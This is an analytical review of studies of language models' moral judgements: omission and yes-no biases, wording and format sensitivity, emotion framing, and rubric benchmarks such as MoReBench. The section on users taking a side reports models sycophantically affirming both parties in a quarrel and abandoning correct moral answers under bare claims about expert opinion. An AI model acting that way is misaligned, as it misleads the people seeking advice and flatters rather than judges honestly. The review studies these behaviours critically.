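Asking both ways also lets researchers separate a model's preference between acting and refraining from a lean towards the word "yes" or "no". Suppose a model answers "no" 70% of the time to both "should I act?" and "should I refrain?". It recommends acting in 30% of its replies to the first question and 70% of its replies to the second. The average is 50%, so it has no preference between acting and refraining, and the 40-point gap is yes-no bias, in this case a lean towards "no". Someone who had asked only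 "should I act?" would have mistaken the 70% "no" for omission bias, a preference for inaction even when its results are as bad or worse.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, looked for both biases in four studies. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In the first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, which set self-interest against the good of the group. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

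The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, and they favoured inaction more than people did in the other thirteen dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Someone who shares Foot's view of negative duties has a good reason to refrain when acting would violate one. That reason doesn't apply when acting breaks no rule, so the preference for inaction in those cases looks much more like a bias.

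Cheung and colleagues recruited 474 people for their second study and reworded the dilemmas to tell the two biases apart. They preregistered this study, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. The omission bias remained, and most of the models also tended to answer "no". In a preprint of the paper, they had named GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to answer "no".

The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was at fault. According to 404 Media, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for the 491 human participants and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. The wording therefore affected people too, though less than the models, and psychologists documented omission bias in people long before anyone looked for it in software. At the largest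 gap, the wording changes about one piece of advice in three, compared with about one in twenty for the human participants.

Omission bias may also explain some of the models' altruism. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time on questions about helping others, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that you hate but that helps many people.

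To find out where the biases come from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 in a fourth study. One was trained only to predict text, another was also post-trained as a chat model, and the third, Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Centaur had further training too but did not show them, so the cause must be something specific to training for chat.

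Maier concluded that asking people how much they like a model's replies is not enough to detect such biases. One plausible reason is that a rater normally sees one reply to one wording. "No, I'd stay on the call" can seem sensible to someone who hasn't seen the reply to the opposite question. The comparison covers only one model family, and the text-prediction version's low bias is hard to interpret because a network with no settled answers to a dilemma would also show little bias.

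Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar lean when he tested models for acquiescence bias, the tendency of people who answer surveys to agree with whatever the question states. The models leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

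### Labels, positions and close calls

Other superficial features of a question can also change the answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined Takemoto's first Moral Machine study of language models, in which each model chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". Changing these labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the models' preferences, and swapping the labels between the two scenarios also made a notable difference.

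Oh and Demberg also found that traits such as age did not appear equally often under each label in the scenarios. If choosing "Case 1" saved the young in 60% of scenarios and the old in 40%, a model that always answered "Case 1" regardless of age would seem to favour the young with an effect of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When they rebuilt the scenarios with the traits evenly spread, some models showed no significant preference on several traits.

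Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models cannot be upheld. That is fair for the study they repeated, whose models included Llama 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4, but they did not test the later studies of 52 models and 75 configurations. The 52-model study used the same two labels, so its smaller effects would be more convincing if someone reproduced them with different labels. The study in 107 languages is less open to this doubt because Jin and colleagues presented the two options in both orders.

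In a typical yes-no question, a model that leans towards "no" might be favouring the word itself, the option listed second, or the rejection of what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations by varying whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed an action, varying whether "yes" or "no" came first, and replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B. He put twenty dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models with various reasoning settings, asking 1.35 million questions in all. His measure of bias runs from −1, when a model always says "no", to 1, when it always says "yes".

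Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position, and with neutral labels the model showed no clear lean towards rejecting proposals. It would have been a mistake to call it cautious. (Some of its answers were unusable, so the figures are less certain than most of the others.)

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. Its score on ordinary yes-no questions was only −0.08, which would pass most tests. But with neutral labels, it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whichever position was in the question. It tended to approve of an action when asked whether it approved, and to oppose the same action when asked whether it opposed it. A lean towards the word "no" may have hidden this in the ordinary test. Huang treats approving and opposing as exact opposites, although someone who is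 neutral does neither. Still, neutrality wouldn't explain a lean towards affirming both.

Huang found no steady improvement from older models to newer ones. Reasoning reduced bias in some models when they actually used it. Sonnet 4.5's score moved 0.70 closer to zero with reasoning on, and all of Claude Opus 5's biases were small at its highest reasoning setting. In Sonnet 4.6, extensive reasoning nearly removed the bias towards a position, but the bias towards a word remained.

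The biases were strongest where a model had little preference between the options. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model picks a given option:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m) ÷ s))

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the option, from −1 to 1, which Huang measured separately by having it rate each course of action. The effect of the wording is m, which is added for one wording and subtracted for the other, and s sets how gradually the answer shifts from one option to the other as θ changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. When the model favours neither option, θ is 0, and it picks the option 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. When it strongly favours the option, with θ at 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The same value of m therefore produces a gap of 46 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

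So a test made up of easy cases can make a suggestible model look steady. The main evidence that newer models have overcome this suggestibility is Madur's test, in which five models each changed one verdict or none across ten pairs of paraphrases. That result is encouraging, but less so if few of the ten cases were close calls.

There is also good evidence that the models have fairly stable preferences despite these effects. Huang gave them each scenario with two courses of action, let them state a decision in their own words, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The decisions also closely matched the models' separate ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. But the dilemmas are well known, so the models' preferences about an unfamiliar quarrel could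 be less settled.

### The same quarrel told differently

People who ask for advice about their own lives tell a story rather than choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the same story can be told in many ways. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 on Am I the Asshole? and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2025 or earlier. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

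Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, and six added or replaced a line to push blame towards one side. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them kept the central conflict.

Surface edits to a post changed 7.5% of verdicts, and shifts in viewpoint changed 24.3%. To measure how often verdicts change when the post stays the same, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times and counted the posts on which a model's verdicts differed. The rate ranged from about 4% for GPT-4.1 to 13% for DeepSeek, so they treat the effect of surface edits as mostly noise.

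That comparison slightly favours the models, because random variation alone would produce fewer flips than the noise floor suggests. A post counts fully towards the floor even if only one of its three original verdicts differs from the others, whereas a flip is one new verdict that differs from the majority of those three. Even without correcting for this, GPT-4.1's verdicts changed after 7.3% of surface edits, well above its floor of 3.9%. Trivial edits probably have a small real effect on some models.

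The researchers also measured how undecided a model was about each dilemma. They took 200 posts, asked for a verdict on each fifteen times, and calculated the normalised entropy of the answers:

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) ÷ log 5

Each p is the share of answers that gave one of the five possible verdicts, and a verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 when all fifteen answers agree and 1 when they are spread equally over the five verdicts. If twelve answers give one verdict and three give another, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the sum is about 0.50, and dividing it by log 5, which is about 1.61, gives 0.31. If fourteen answers agree and one differs, the result is 0.15, close to DeepSeek's average of 0.157. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043.

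Rewriting also changed the verdict more often on dilemmas with higher entropy. The predicted chance of a change was between 15% and 25%, depending on the model, at an entropy of 0.05, and between 35% and 55% at 0.4. The correlation between entropy and changed verdicts was moderate, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Verdicts that no one or everyone was at fault changed much more often than verdicts that blamed only the other party.

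Some instability is arguably reasonable in these cases, because when two readings of a quarrel are about equally good, a small change of emphasis may change a careful human judge's verdict too. But these are also the cases in which people most want advice, and 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

Some verdicts may have changed with the viewpoint for good reason. One rewrite kept the first person but dropped the language of the forum, so "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?", which is a different question. Someone who forgets to pass on a message is at fault for the confusion, but few people would call him an asshole for it. The other rewrite told the story in the third person, called the narrator "the main person", and changed the most verdicts, 27.3%. A reader may trust an outside account of a quarrel more than a participant's, which is a sensible reason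 to judge it differently. Both rewrites tended to move verdicts from blaming one party towards blaming everyone or no one, which fits these explanations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of viewpoint can alter how prominent someone's intentions seem.

Sensitivity to wording remains a practical problem for users. A woman may get a different verdict on the same quarrel if she writes about "two sisters" instead of "my sister and me", and she is unlikely to know that the wording mattered.

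### Adding an emotion

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to each situation without changing the act. "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy…" in one version and "Feeling remorse, …" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest for Qwen-3-8B, a small model, whose ratings on 4,678 contested situations rose by 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less.

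An emotion is sometimes relevant to how we judge an act. Some of the added phrases, such as "out of anger", supply a motive, and remorse suggests that the person recognises a wrong. Remorse raised the ratings, despite being a negative emotion. Saim and Jiang ran a better test on claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. Two claims in each group are reasonable, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, and two are not, such as expecting it because "I cheated on him". All four received the same emotion, so the reasonable claims should still have been rated higher. In up to 20% of cases, depending on the model, the unreasonable claims were rated higher instead. People who rated the altered situations showed no systematic shift.

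Other additions to a story are details a model ought to weigh. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added emotional details, relationships, or further consequences to cases about breaking a rule. Most of the additions made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule, and consequences had the largest average effect. A model that ignored consequences would be a poor adviser, so such a shift is evidence of fragility only if it is out of proportion to what the researchers added.

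### Verdict first, reasons first or no instructions

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the story as it was and changed how they asked for a verdict. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed this order. Another moved the instructions out of the user's message and into the developer's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt. None of this adds any information about the quarrel, yet the formats agreed on only 67.6% of verdicts across a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts.

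Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on unaltered posts but only 11% of Claude's. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent of the four models when the question stayed the same, so a model that answers repeated questions consistently may still change its verdicts when the format changes. When the models gave their explanation before the verdict, they more often spread the blame or assigned none. Four models built for longer reasoning, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats.

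van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison isn't quite even, because they chose the 1,200 posts to contain equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The sample therefore contained an unusually large share of fragile cases, and a typical set of posts would have shown better agreement. Format effects of more than 20% on posts that nobody had altered are still large.

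The biggest change came when the researchers removed the instructions and gave the model only the post, as an ordinary user might. A classifier then sorted the free-form replies into the same five categories. About 55% of the verdicts differed from those in the standard format. The model gave no verdict in 21% of replies, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many replies offered support and practical suggestions instead.

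Part of the 55% is probably classification error. Two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed on the category only 66% of the time, although they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator. The fall in blame is too large for sorting errors alone to explain. Huang's models nearly always chose an action in free text, but he had shown them two courses of action and asked for a decision. The models in this study could respond as they liked and often gave no judgment, so forced-choice results are a poor guide to what a user will read when the model isn't asked to choose.

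### When the user takes a side

A user who asks about a quarrel usually has a stake in the answer. If a model were sycophantic, and shifted its answers towards what the user seems to want or believe, its verdict would depend on who was asking.

Across all the posts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, lines of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas sycophantic models would have sided with the narrator more often. A line saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share by 4.3 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her severely anxious. Three of the four models at first said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," those three blamed him, and Claude's explanation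 called him paternalistic.

Giving some weight to what other people thought is reasonable, since they may have known things the post left out. Penalising people for defending their own conduct is harder to justify, because innocent people do that too.

A model can also be sycophantic by siding with whichever party describes the conflict. Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested this in *ELEPHANT* (2025) by presenting conflicts from the forum with opposing framings. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's summary, models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. Two sisters who each asked about the same argument could both come away believing that the model was on their side. The model would contradict itself if it told each sister that she was right and the other was wrong, but not necessarily if it told each that her feelings were understandable.

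The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the caffeine case, only the narrator's confidence changed, whereas Cheng and colleagues changed which side's account the model was given. A model may treat a narrator's insistence that he is blameless with suspicion and still accept most of his version of events. For a user, the more useful check is to rewrite the story as the other person would tell it and ask again.

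Users also push back after an answer. *TrolleyBench*, a benchmark for ethical consistency, follows each dilemma with clarifying and contradictory questions and checks whether the model's yes-or-no answers remain consistent. Models including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 were only moderately consistent. But a model is right to change its answer when a follow-up question reveals a consideration that the first answer missed.

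Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to measure whether models change their answers only when they should. They gave nine older models, from small Llama models to GPT-4o, factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one of the answers, without giving any argument for it. Sometimes the claim pointed to the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and sometimes away from it. They call the ratio between the two kinds of yielding compliance asymmetry:

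A = share of wrong answers corrected under a helpful claim ÷ share of right answers abandoned under a misleading one

A ratio above 1 means that a model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8% of their right ones, and the nine ratios averaged 1.58. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, with an average ratio of 1.04. The models were about as easy to talk out of a right moral answer as a wrong one, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

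The moral result has a serious weakness, however, because the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly before any pressure, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one both amount to dropping its first answer, so the two rates should be similar and their ratio close to 1. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis with only confident answers, and again with only questions on which most of the models agreed, but neither step makes the first answers match the labels.

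GPT-4o answered only 48.6% of the questions correctly, which is surprisingly low. The questions come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements that also supplied Saim and Jiang's claims about who deserves dinner. GPT-4o can probably make distinctions as simple as the one between an anniversary and an affair, so the low score may come from the way the researchers converted the items into A-or-B questions. A better test would use moral questions that the models answer well without pressure, and check whether they still give way equally in both directions.

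On average, the models still gave up more than a third of their moral answers after a strongly worded claim about what experts think, with no argument to support it. Expert opinion can be some evidence even on a moral question, so models should sometimes change their answers in response to it, but a bare claim seems a weak reason to do so this often. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made them yield more, about 51% of the time in both directions. Telling them to judge independently of what others thought reduced the rate to about 17%, but they then accepted fewer helpful corrections too.

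## How well models reason about dilemmas when experts grade the reasoning

A model's verdict on a dilemma may depend on the wording, and for many dilemmas nobody can say which verdict is correct. Some researchers therefore grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. For example, two people may disagree about whether an exhausted teacher should leave her job but agree that a good answer should cover her students, her health and her finances.

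Grading the reasoning also avoids rewarding a model merely for matching popular opinion. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to maths questions, including mistakes like thinking that division always makes numbers smaller.

### How MoReBench grades an answer

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of them, the model advises a person, such as a teacher. In the rest, an AI system has to act, such as a chess academy's AI tutor that must decide whether to give less help to students who have come to depend on it. The researchers drew on earlier collections of dilemmas, ethics casebooks and debate competitions, and used a language model to make many of the cases harder to decide.

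For each case, an expert wrote a rubric, a weighted list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. The 53 experts had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and about two-thirds had doctorates. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could change it. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, about 23 per case. The experts had instructions to keep the rubrics neutral between moral theories and to include only points that most good answers would make, whatever their conclusion.

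Each criterion has a nonzero weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 means an answer that omits the point is fundamentally flawed, and −3 marks an error that makes the answer harmful or worthless. Experts also assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, reasoning logically (here meaning explaining how the considerations weigh against one another), reaching a helpful outcome, and avoiding a harmful one.

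GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, grades the answers against a standard set by experts. It reads an answer and one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. To check its grading, two experts graded answers from three models on 100 cases. GPT-oss-120b scored 77 for agreement with an expert, and the experts scored 75 for agreement with each other. The measure gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" decisions, and 100 is perfect agreement.

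The judge is about as reliable as a second expert, but this is only limited reassurance. If both experts said "met" equally often, a score of 75 would correspond to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chiu and colleagues report 0.75 on that scale and call it excellent, which seems inconsistent with their own table.

One of the published rubrics concerns the leader of a climbing team in the Himalayas. Alex, the team's most reliable climber, has early signs of altitude sickness, but turning back would cost the team its only chance this season to collect medical data. Five of the rubric's 20 criteria, in shortened form, are:

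- summarises the conflict between the research and a team member's safety (+3)
- explains that turning back could cost the world a treatment for oxygen deprivation (+3)
- identifies Alex as the strongest climber (+2)
- states a clear conclusion (+3)
- recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya, the team's physiologist (−3)

The score is the share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs, that the answer handles correctly:

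score = (|p₁|c₁ + |p₂|c₂ + … + |pₙ|cₙ) ÷ (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ|)

Here p is a criterion's weight. The value of c is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. (The formula printed in the paper would run from −1 to 1, but the researchers describe a scale from 0 to 100, and their published scores fit the version above.)

Suppose an answer summarises the conflict and concludes that the team should turn back, but mentions neither the treatment nor Alex's strength. It earns 3 points for the summary, 3 for the conclusion and 3 for not suggesting that anyone leave Alex behind, for a total of 9 out of 14, or 64%. If it had suggested leaving Alex behind, it would have scored 6 out of 14, or 43%.

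A blank answer would score 6 of the 51 points on the full rubric, or 12%, because an answer earns credit for every mistake it avoids. Some criteria are also odd. The case calls Alex the most reliable climber, not the strongest, so a model that repeated the facts accurately might lose two points. The criteria weren't supposed to overlap, but three of them, worth 9 points in total, each reward some form of recognising the conflict between the research and the climber's safety.

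### What the models scored

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 of the cases, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They graded both the reasoning traces and the final answers. The averages across the 14 models were:

| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Satisfied in reasoning traces | Satisfied in final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
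| Clear process | 13% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Logical process | 24% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 16% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 8% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

The paper's text gives lower figures for the traces, 41.5% for logical process and 77.5% for harmlessness. These figures don't match the paper's table, but MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, repeats them.

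Chiu and colleagues conclude that models are good at avoiding harm and poor at logical moral reasoning, but the two scores aren't really comparable. Both harmlessness criteria in the Himalayan case describe things to avoid, so an empty response would meet both, whereas the logical criteria require an answer to make particular connections. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a logical criterion in the chess case because its trace didn't mention that relying on the AI tutor could hurt students' tournament results. That point is worth making, but omitting it is hardly an error of logic.

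The traces are a doubtful basis for ranking models because companies with closed models often release only a summary of the trace. Gemini's summaries mostly describe what the model is about to consider. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces, the lowest of the 14 models, but 74.3 on its final answers, the fifth highest. The final answers, which are what users read, averaged 72.3 and ranged from 63.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 77.6 for the larger of two Qwen3 models.

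Longer answers have more room to meet criteria. The two Claude models wrote between 2,000 and 2,300 characters on average and had the lowest scores, while most of the others wrote between 4,000 and 6,400. A version called MoReBench-Hard corrects for this by dividing a model's score by the average length of its answers in thousands of characters. Claude Sonnet 4 then goes from last to first, with 30.6, and the top Qwen model falls to 12.9.

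This correction goes much too far. Negative criteria make up about 10% of the benchmark's total weight, so a model that always replied with 200 characters of harmless platitudes would score about 10 before the correction and 50 after it, far above Claude. Because the correction replaces a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones, neither ranking is a good guide to which model reasons best.

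A good score is also hard to define. For 30 of the cases, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words at three levels of quality, from middle-school pupil to trained philosopher. The scores for the three levels differed significantly. The philosopher-level arguments averaged 0.53, and a second group's arguments for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55, so neither side had a clear advantage under the rubrics.

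If those scores are on the same scale as the models', as the paper implies, the experts' best work earned 53 to 55% and the average model's answer 72%. Length doesn't fully explain the gap, since both Claude models scored above 60% with answers that are typically shorter than 500 words. Thirty cases is a small sample, and the experts and the models worked under different instructions. Still, a score of 72% can't show that models reason badly if philosophers who are trying to reason well get 55%. A good philosophical argument may meet fewer criteria because it develops a few points thoroughly.

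### The weak link with other tests

A model's score on MoReBench correlated only weakly with its scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and with its popularity among users. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 for the traces and from −0.12 to 0.43 for the final answers. Chiu and colleagues take this to mean that skill in science and mathematics doesn't carry over to moral reasoning. Bigger models did not reliably do better, as GPT-5-mini scored 75.6 on its final answers and GPT-5 scored 73.2.

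With only 14 models, though, a correlation of 0.43 means the true relationship could be anything from slightly negative to strongly positive. The models were also all fairly capable, with final scores within about 14 points of each other. A link that is obvious across weak and strong models can disappear in a group this similar, much as height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players. Moral reasoning may therefore still improve along with other abilities.

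### Reasoning within one moral theory

A smaller set of 150 cases tests whether models can reason within a moral theory they are told to use. There are 30 cases for each of five theories:

- **Kantian deontology**: act only on principles you could consistently want everyone to act on.
- **Benthamite act utilitarianism**: do whatever produces the most good, on balance, for everyone affected.
- **Aristotelian virtue ethics**: do what a person of good character would do.
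- **Scanlonian contractualism**: an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.
- **Gauthierian contractarianism**: follow the rules that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a bargain.

Final answers averaged 77.4 for the Kantian cases, 76.0 for the utilitarian ones, 73.5 for virtue ethics, 73.1 for contractualism and 68.8 for contractarianism. The traces also scored highest on the Kantian and utilitarian cases and lowest on the contractarian ones. Chiu and colleagues describe this as partiality towards Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and suggest that the academic literature or the way developers train models may be responsible.

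The researchers told each model which theory to apply and gave it a definition, so the scores measure how well the model applied the theory. "Partiality" is the wrong word because it implies that the model favours the theory. Each theory also had its own cases and rubrics, and the statistical test adjusted for differences between models but apparently not between rubrics. The contractarian rubrics may simply have been harder to satisfy.

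### Were the rubrics too narrow?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench underestimates models because its open question doesn't prompt them to include every point they could, and its rubrics don't credit some reasonable points they do include.

To test the first claim, they had models write rubrics, as the experts had. GPT-oss-120b then checked whether each human criterion made the same underlying point as something in the model's rubric. On 100 cases, the rubrics from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the human criteria by weight. The models' open answers to the same cases had scored 71.9, 68.2 and 70.9, respectively.

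Different prompts explain part of this gap. The rubric prompt required at least 20 points, while MoReBench's required only reasoning and a decision. A model may be able to produce a point on request even if it left that point out of its answer, so Zhu and Lazar are right that the open answers understate models' knowledge. But choosing what to mention is also part of reasoning. Twenty considerations would be too many for the expedition leader, who has minutes to decide.

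The capture scores also seem inflated. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7% of the human criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open answers scored only 54.1. Either the model knows nearly everything a philosopher would mention, or any list of 20 or more general points will match most of the criteria. Comparing the human criteria with a model's rubric for a different case would help to separate these explanations, because it would show how many criteria an unrelated list matches.

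Zhu and Lazar also counted the points unique to each rubric in 100 cases, which they chose because the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. One case asked whether a journalist should write a feature on a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct. Only the human rubric included the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the piece anyway. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that the journalist's love of the band could bias him.

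About 45% of the points unique to models fell under "practical wisdom or framing", such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. Much of this is advice on how to write a good answer to any dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers wouldn't count it as moral content. Humans and models were nearly equal on consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 points unique to humans and 878 to models. These counts pool 11 comparisons for each case, one for each model rubric against the same human rubric.

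### Rewriting the criteria

Second, they claim that many human criteria broke MoReBench's own rule by requiring a point that a good answer could leave out. In a case about refusing medication, for example, one criterion rewarded saying that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice would set a bad precedent, though someone could give excellent advice without mentioning this.

GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases and proposed a new version of each one it rated too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each proposal. Together they changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. When GPT-oss-120b regraded the same answers, the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

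Nearly all of the gain came from the rewritten criteria. For three of the stronger models, the average score on these rose from 58.5 to 96.3, while the average on the unchanged criteria stayed at about 87. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the rewriting removed obstacles in the wording. But the rewritten criteria seem to be easier than the ones that needed no repair, since repair alone should have raised scores only to about 87. If they had stopped there, about three-quarters of the gain would have remained, and the mean would have been roughly 85.

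The rule also pushes scores up. A criterion that most good answers meet can separate good answers from bad ones but not from excellent ones. It is fair to hold Chiu and colleagues to the rule they chose, but a test that follows it strictly measures adequacy, and a score of 89% means that models usually cover what a decent answer would cover.

Some of the human criteria were more demanding for good reason. In a case about retracting a scientific paper, a human criterion required the answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affected the reasoning. The matching criterion in a model's rubric required the answer only to acknowledge the legal risks. An answer from DeepSeek V3.2 met the model's criterion but failed the human one. Explaining how a consideration affects the conclusion is a large part of moral reasoning, though Zhu and Lazar treat such differences as a matter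 of wording.

Models did the flagging, rewriting, reviewing and marking. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models scored, but their role in the process doesn't seem to have inflated their own scores, which rose by 19.6 and 17.3 points, close to the average of 18.4. A shared preference among models for criteria written the way models write would be harder to detect. When three models judged whether criteria were general enough, they passed an average of 81% of those written by models and 60% of those written by humans. All three rejected only 24% of the human criteria, so rewriting only those would have changed about half as many. Philosophers could settle much of this by repeating the check without knowing whether a human or a model wrote each criterion.

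Gemma 3 4B, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on the rewritten criteria, against 89.9 for GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. The scores could also mean that the test doesn't distinguish strong reasoners from weak ones. The same doubt applies to MoReBench's original criteria, on which the two models were already nearly level, at 69.7 and 70.2.

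Both versions are limited because they check an answer one point at a time. An answer could mention the risk to Alex, the lost data and the difficulty of a rescue, then recommend continuing for a reason that contradicts all three, and still meet most of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the rubric method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning, and that nobody can tell whether a score is above or below human level unless people do the same analysis. The closest thing to such a comparison is with the experts' arguments on 30 cases, and it favours the models.

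Together, the two papers support the modest claim that, when a dilemma is set out clearly, current models mention most of the considerations a philosopher would want to see, and more when asked to be thorough. How well they weigh those considerations is still largely unmeasured.

### When nobody points out what matters

The Himalayan case mentions the grant funding, the reputations, the possible treatments, Alex's confusion and the difficulty of a rescue, and then sets out what the leader would gain and lose either way. A model can meet several of the criteria for identifying considerations by repeating the question. Kilov and colleagues object that cases like this largely pick out the relevant facts for the model, while in real life a person first has to notice which facts matter.

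The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in two experiments. For each case, a model or a person had to pick out the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a judgement, and say what further information would help. In each experiment, about 590 members of the public, who were not experts, then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

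The first experiment used 12 short cases from published datasets. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. For the second, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, based on unpublished stories, that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language. Three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. The models and lay people did not differ significantly in explaining why those facts mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

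The size of these effects depends on a statistical model called Bradley-Terry, which gives each competitor a strength β and predicts how often one beats another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Claude's strength at picking out relevant features was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, with lay people's strength set at 0. At those strengths, raters would prefer Claude's answer to a lay person's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% in the second. The figure for GPT-4o was 58% in the first experiment and not significantly different from 50% in the second.

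The human answers were also better than typical, because the researchers picked the best of several people's answers to each case but used each model's first answer. This makes the first experiment, in which models matched or beat the human answers, more impressive than it looks. The models that did worse than humans in the second experiment were being compared with the best of several lay people's answers.

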